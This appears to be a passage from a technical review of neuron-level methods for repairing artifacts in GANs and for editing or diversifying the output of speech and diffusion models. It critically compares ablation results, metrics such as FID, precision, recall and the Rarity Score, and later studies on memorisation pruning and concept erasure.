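| Rate up to 70% | 240.8 | 241.2 | 259.0 | 233.3 | 277.7 | 342.5 |
| Rate above 70% | 74.1 | 124.1 | 118.6 | 147.2 | 155.1 | 163.0 |
| Random 30% of active neurons | 43.5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

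The chosen setting lowers FID from 48.9 to 29.6, while random ablation in the same three layers raises it to 178.0. However, the two methods don't necessarily remove the same number of neurons. Random ablation always removes 30% of the active neurons, whereas the share of active neurons that are low-rate varies by image. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing more neurons rather than from removing the wrong ones.

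At layer 0 alone, random ablation does slightly better than the 30% threshold (43.5 against 44.9). Random ablation at layer 1 also improves on no ablation. So some of the improvement in the earliest layers doesn't depend on which neurons one removes. The case for choosing neurons by activation rate is stronger at layer 3, where low-rate ablation gives 31.9 and random ablation gives 55.4.

The 29.6 is also the best result from 24 settings measured on the same images, which makes it a little optimistic. Several other settings come close, so the result isn't just luck. But the table has no row for normal images, so readers can't calculate what share of the gap between defective and normal faces the method closes, as they can for the 2021 method.

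Choi and colleagues expect the method to work better on aligned datasets, such as the face photographs, than on the more varied LSUN scenes. This makes sense because each activation rate applies to one position in the grid. In aligned faces, that position nearly always shows the same part of the head. In pictures of churches, it may show a tower, a tree or the sky, so a low rate may just mean that the tower is usually somewhere else.

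### Rare images and broken images

Choi and colleagues suspect that generators use low-rate neurons to make unusual content, and that artifacts are failed attempts at it. To examine this, they generated 50,000 images with each of six generators and selected the 2,000 with the fewest active low-rate neurons and the 2,000 with the most:

| Generator and dataset | Precision, fewest | Precision, most | Recall, fewest | Recall, most |
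| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGGAN faces | 0.925 | 0.457 | 0.106 | 0.319 |
| PGGAN cats | 0.845 | 0.475 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| PGGAN churches | 0.899 | 0.417 | 0.191 | 0.363 |
| StyleGAN2 faces | 0.909 | 0.762 | 0.215 | 0.476 |
| StyleGAN2 cats | 0.920 | 0.639 | 0.140 | 0.403 |
| StyleGAN2 churches | 0.832 | 0.494 | 0.223 | 0.365 |

In all six tests, images with many low-rate neurons have lower precision and higher recall, meaning they are less realistic on average but cover more of the variety of real photographs. Setting the low-rate neurons to zero could therefore remove variety along with the defects.

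The paper doesn't report recall after ablation, so how much variety the repair removes is unknown. FID doesn't isolate this loss because it measures realism and variety together. The artifact labels don't capture it either. Choi and colleagues counted a face as an artifact if it contained a strange object resembling a hat, a hand or a microphone. If ablation replaces a badly drawn hat with an ordinary bare head, the image is better by this standard, but the generator's output is also less varied.

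The recall figures may exaggerate how much variety could be lost. *Rarity Score* explains that a generated image far from the others gets a large sphere, which can cover many real images and raise recall. Broken images may well be isolated like this, so part of the higher recall could come from the defects.

Other ways of sorting images show a similar trade-off. Jeong and colleagues found higher precision and slightly lower recall in low-CLA images than in high-CLA ones. For StyleGAN2, though, the low-CLA group kept much more recall than truncation, a common method that improves images by moving their codes toward the average code. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Xu, Le and Samaras, 2024) ranked images by how close their codes are to those of training images. The top-ranked images, from the densest areas, again had high precision and low recall in both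 StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model.

Separating unusual images from broken ones requires a measure that works on single images, so the group developed the Rarity Score with researchers at the company NAVER. It uses the same spheres around real images as precision does. A generated image's score is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains it, so an image inside two spheres with radii of 2 and 5 scores 2. A high score means that even the smallest sphere is large, so real images are sparse there. An image outside every sphere gets no score, because no real image is close enough to suggest that it is realistic.

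The highest-scoring faces from StyleGAN2 had colourful make-up or elaborate hats, and the lowest-scoring ones looked like formal portraits. Of five face generators, StyleGAN2 had the highest average score among its rarest images, higher than that of real photographs, so it has a lot of unusual content that could be lost.

Computing the score before and after a repair could distinguish two outcomes that FID mixes. An image that gains a score after having none has probably become more realistic, while one whose score drops from high to low has become more ordinary. None of the group's three 2022 papers reports this test.

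The score would need to be used carefully in such a test. Hwang and colleagues point out that it doesn't accurately measure naturalness, so a scored image can still look wrong. The score also depends on the network that supplies the features. The rarest faces were those with face paint when one network was used, and those at unusual angles when another was used. Xu and colleagues note that the score correlates positively with FID for some networks and negatively for others.

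### Whether the two methods find the same neurons

CLA and activation rates both identify neurons that are active in a small part of the latent space, and both lead to interventions in the early layers, but they can give different results for the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active in a single large region holding 20% of all codes would count as low-rate, but its CLA would be low for a code deep inside the region, because the change points are far away. A neuron that is active in many small pockets that together hold 60% of the codes would have a high CLA in each pocket, although its rate is well above the threshold. CLA also grows with the strength of the activation, which the rate does not measure.

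Neither paper tests whether the two methods select the same neurons. Even their results for StyleGAN2 faces, which both papers cover, don't allow an indirect comparison. Jeong and colleagues report the Realism Score of images that CLA selected, while Choi and colleagues report the FID of images that people labelled as defective. If the two methods largely agree, activation rates are the better choice because they take less computation, with 30,000 runs once per generator compared with about 10,000 per image for CLA.

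## What the repairs show about a model's internals, and how later work changed the approach

All three methods improve many defective images by weakening or switching off parts of a generator. When the first paper appeared in June 2021, the team drew a larger conclusion, telling the press that "even sufficiently trained models contain untrained or incorrectly trained internal components", according to Kim in *AI Automatically Corrects Sentences, Translations, and Image Errors*. Kim also wrote that flawed output makes generative models hard to use in areas such as defence, healthcare and manufacturing. KAIST's engineering webzine called the method of Tousi and colleagues crucial "for mission-critical applications" and described the defective units as the cause of the artifacts.

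These statements conflate three claims: that a unit is active where the defect appears, that weakening the unit removes the defect, and that the unit is badly trained.

### Overlap, control and fault

Overlap is the easiest to show, because it only requires comparing the unit's active area with the defective area. But a unit that draws every kind of background will overlap with any defect in the background. Ruling this out also requires knowing how often the unit is active in the same place in normal images, which the defective score does not measure.

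Showing that certain units control defects requires intervening on them and comparing the effect with that of other units. The evidence for control is fairly good, since ablating high-DS units worked better than ablating random units on all three datasets in the 2021 paper. But the control is far from complete, as about half of the corrected images still had defects.

Neither result shows that the unit is faulty. A unit in layer 6 may pass on a bad pattern that an earlier layer produced, and turning the unit off could then remove the defect even though the fault lies earlier. Better evidence would be that removing the unit does not degrade normal images, or that changing only the unit's weights removes the defect.

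Much of what the group found suggests that defects do not come from isolated faulty units. Several units contributed to the same texture error, and some corrections also turned a head or changed a building, which suggests that the weakened units also helped to draw the good parts of the picture. The droplets in the first StyleGAN are a more extreme case, because they seem to have been a side effect of something the generator needed.

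Sequential correction always weakens the top 20% of a layer's units, however well developers trained the generator, so the length of the list of bad units isn't evidence either.

It is defensible to make a weaker claim than the press statement does, that a trained generator contains parts that do more harm than good in some images, and this is enough to make repair useful. People using a generator in a mission-critical application would also need to know in advance which images the repair will fail to fix or will damage, and the group's experiments don't provide that information.

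### Hidden or removed

The most informative outside test concerns memorisation. Text-to-image diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly when given its original caption. Researchers had stopped this by finding the responsible weights and pruning them (setting them to zero). *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pruning had removed the pictures from the model.

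They compared two pruning methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion. NeMo, which Hintersdorf had earlier helped to develop, removes whole neurons from layers that connect the caption to the image. Wanda removes individual weights from other layers. After pruning, the researchers took the caption's text embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and adjusted it in 50 small steps to try to bring the picture back. The table gives the share of memorised pictures that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts:

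| Treatment | Version 1.4, original captions | Version 1.4, adjusted embeddings | Version 2.0, original captions | Version 2.0, adjusted embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | – | 1.00 | – |
| NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | – | 0.02 | – | 0.06 |

With enough steps, this kind of search can make a model produce almost any picture, so the result had to be compared with a search for pictures the model had not memorised. The same 50 steps reproduced almost none of those, and reproducing them reliably took more than 500. Pruning had therefore stopped the caption from producing the memorised picture but had not removed the picture from the model. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% did remove the memorised pictures, but it badly damaged the model's other output.

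Kowalczuk and colleagues then took one memorised picture and started the search from 100 random embeddings, and every search produced a copy. The model's activations differed about as much between these embeddings as between captions for different pictures, so the pruning methods selected different weights. Wanda's selections for two embeddings of the same picture had an overlap (IoU) below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's selections overlapped more, partly because the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

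Fine-tuning the whole model on such embeddings removed nearly all the copies, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The shifting selections are stronger evidence that the memory was spread out than this result is, since changing every weight would also erase a memory stored in only a few.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to defects in GANs. A missing neck recurs across many faces, whereas a memorised picture is a single, very specific output, so it is more plausible that a shared part of the network contributes to the missing necks. The goals also differ, because a copyright holder wants the picture to be unrecoverable, but someone who uses a GAN draws random latent codes and has no reason to search for one that restores a defect. A repair that works for nearly all random codes is good enough for them, even if the generator could still produce the defect. This is the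 best defence of unit-level repair, and it doesn't depend on the units being faulty.

The same search could test the fault claim by adjusting a corrected GAN's latent code to try to bring a defect back. If that were easy, the correction would have only hidden the defect, as pruning did with memorised pictures. The group's GAN papers report no such search.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

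Work on removing whole concepts, such as horses or nudity, from image generators gives mixed evidence about how localized those concepts are. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) notes that a single neuron may carry information about several concepts, which makes it hard to remove just one. But its experiments indicate that concepts sit in specific internal representations rather than spreading evenly through the network. Researchers also have not settled on how large a part to target. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes current methods that select single weights, neurons, whole blocks of layers or particular generation steps.

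A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, which would make it a cleaner unit to edit. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that such features were good at locating an object in the image but poor at removing it. Weak suppression left horses in the picture, and strong suppression caused severe artifacts because it produced activations unlike any the model normally generates.

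Even a feature that overlaps an object almost perfectly doesn't necessarily give control over that object. Cassano and colleagues got better results by using the features only to find the object, then replacing the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image. Their average score on a standard removal test reached 95.33%.

Their finding also suggests another explanation for the damage in the GAN experiments. Zero is an ordinary value for one neuron, but hundreds of zeros at once may be a combination that the later layers never received in training. Some of the harm from random ablation could then come from this unusual combination rather than from the loss of the features those neurons produced. Sequential correction may reduce this risk by shrinking values.

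### From single units to sets and circuits

Choi's group has moved away from interpreting units one at a time. Its work on image classifiers treats a concept as something many neurons represent together.

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2023), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, return to the group's earlier idea, used for GANs, of treating neurons as boundaries. They record which neurons are on or off for each image, and measure the distance between two images by counting the neurons whose states differ. They then collect the 5 to 10 images nearest to a chosen one and pick about 9 to 15 neurons whose states these images all share but other images mostly don't. Any other image with the same pattern in these neurons should show the same concept.

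In one example, the resulting group contained pictures labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", which all showed a person with a stick. No label in the dataset describes this. The pattern can include inactive neurons, which a search for highly active units would miss.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) also traces the connections between units in different layers. The method starts from units that respond to an image more strongly than to 99% of others. It sets one of these units to zero and looks for units in the next layer whose activation drops sharply. It keeps a connection only if the two units also share enough of the images that activate them most, since a strong effect alone can link unrelated units. Repeating this layer by layer gives a circuit. One picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

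To test the circuits, the researchers ablated their units (set them to zero) and measured the classifier's output score, averaged over 100 images. In ResNet50, the score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Ablating the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66, and ablating units outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. Using equal numbers makes this a better comparison than the random ablation in the low-rate experiments. But the circuits start from units that respond unusually strongly to the image, while many random units are probably almost inactive, so ablating them changes little. Random units with similar activity would be a stricter control.

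The circuits can also help explain an error. The classifier had labelled a schipperke, a breed of dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit for soccer-ball features raised the score of the correct label, as did strengthening a circuit for the dog's features.

KAIST Breakthroughs lists debugging, bias detection and safety among the possible uses of this work, and contrasts it with the view that one neuron corresponds to one concept. Kwon and colleagues are more cautious about how neatly concepts separate, and acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits. A circuit therefore describes how units cooperate better than a list of bad units does, but it has the same weakness, because switching it off may leave another route to the same result.

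### Repairs in speech synthesis

The group's later work most similar to the GAN repairs is on speech. A text-to-speech model usually has an encoder, which turns each letter or speech sound into a vector that depends on its context, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into audio. If the encoder encodes the context incorrectly, the decoder may skip or garble part of the sentence.

*An Automated Method to Correct Artifacts in Neural Text-to-speech Models* (2025), by Seongyeop Jeong, Choi and others, looks for abnormal encoder vectors, which result from wrong relationships between speech sounds, and corrects those relationships. Like the 2022 GAN methods, it needs no retraining or manual marking of errors, but it corrects a vector in its context instead of keeping a fixed list of bad units.

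According to the abstract on the KAIST lab page, errors in matching the text to the audio fell by 25.86% for Tacotron 2 but by only 4.69% for VITS. Objective measures such as the Fréchet Wav2Vec Distance, a counterpart of FID for speech, improved by 2.25% and 0.63%, respectively. In direct comparisons, listeners' ratings rose by 1.34 and 0.52 points. As with the GAN repairs, the benefit depends heavily on the model, and the improvement was clearer in people's ratings than in the distance measure.

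The second speech method gives the user control over the change. Lee, Stitsyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Activation Editing for Post-hoc Prosody and Mispronunciation Correction in TTS Models*, trained a simple predictor to estimate a property such as pitch from an encoder vector in Tacotron 2. To raise the pitch, the method moves the vector in small steps in the direction that raises the prediction:

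$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

Here **x** is the encoder vector, f is the predictor's output and η is the step size. Unrestricted steps can lead to vectors that the encoder would never produce, a problem that Cassano and colleagues later documented in images. The speech researchers therefore made the changes in a compressed space learned from normal vectors.

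Correcting a mispronounced word requires a recording of the right pronunciation as the target. In a test with 78 difficult words, each placed in the sentence "How is ... pronounced?", the correction reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 0.151 to 0.056. Twenty listeners rated the corrected speech 0.764 points higher than the uncorrected speech.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that editing a whole vector ignores what its individual dimensions contribute. Changing the duration of a sound also slightly changed its pitch, a side effect like those of the GAN repairs. They plan to target specific neurons next, so the group is still interested in editing individual units.

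### Variety in diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models build an image over many steps, so researchers can look for when a defect forms as well as where in the network it arises. Two newer methods for these models do not need a list of bad units. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) found that regions that end up defective change abnormally fast during generation and then slow down, while other regions change steadily. *DIAMOND* (2026) reduces artifacts by correcting the path from noise to image at each step in a chosen range.

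Choi's group has used these models mainly for a different purpose, to get more unusual or more varied pictures. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models*, cite *GAN Dissection* among their inspirations but strengthen internal features where the GAN repairs weakened them. Their method, C3, splits a feature map into low frequencies, which carry the broad layout, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It multiplies only the low ones by a factor λ:

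$$f_{\text{new}} = \lambda f_{\text{low}} + f_{\text{high}}$$

Strengthening all frequencies had filled the images with noise and coloured tiles. C3 uses the largest λ that keeps a score for how attractive the images are and how well they match the prompt above a set share, usually 80%, of its original value.

In a user study with Lightning, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, C3 raised the average novelty rating from 2.65 to 4.12 out of 5 but lowered usability, meaning how well the picture showed the requested object, from 4.62 to 4.19. With Turbo, another version, novelty rose from 3.08 to 3.79 and usability fell from 4.49 to 4.14. The prompts contained the word "creative", and C3 produced ordinary images when the word was left out, so it seems to strengthen the model's response to that word. Han and colleagues note that C3 can't help if the model has learned little about what a creative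 version of the object would look like.

The most recent method, DAVE, addresses a different problem, which is that flow models often produce very similar pictures from the same prompt even when the starting noise differs. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) found that early in generation, the features averaged over all image positions were nearly the same for every starting noise. In one block of Stable Diffusion 3, this average accounted for 51.2% of the signal's energy. They argue that training causes this because, when the input is almost pure noise, the safest prediction is the average of all images that fit the prompt, and this fixes the layout before the noise can influence it.

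DAVE shrinks that average, μ, during roughly the first 15–20% of the steps and leaves the differences between positions alone:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \alpha\mu + (h - \mu)$$

If α = 0.25, three positions with values of 6, 8 and 10 (average 8) would become 0, 2 and 4. The differences between them stay the same but make up a larger part of the signal.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with the names of 1,000 object classes as prompts, DAVE raised recall from 0.26 to 0.65 and lowered precision from 0.86 to 0.81. This is the reverse of the trade-off suspected in the GAN repairs, where switching off rarely active neurons may make images more realistic but less varied. An existing setting that makes the model follow the prompt less strictly also raised recall, to 0.51, at the same precision of 0.81, so DAVE's own contribution is smaller than the comparison with the default settings suggests.

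The timing results support Kwon and colleagues' explanation. Intervening in the first steps changed the picture far more (a perceptual difference of 0.717) than intervening in the middle (0.113) or at the end (0.095). The choice of block mattered less. When DAVE used blocks chosen at random from those whose averages agreed across starting noises, recall still reached 0.54 and precision stayed at 0.86. On another model, FLUX.1-dev, random selection raised recall from 0.31 to 0.60 but lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.69.
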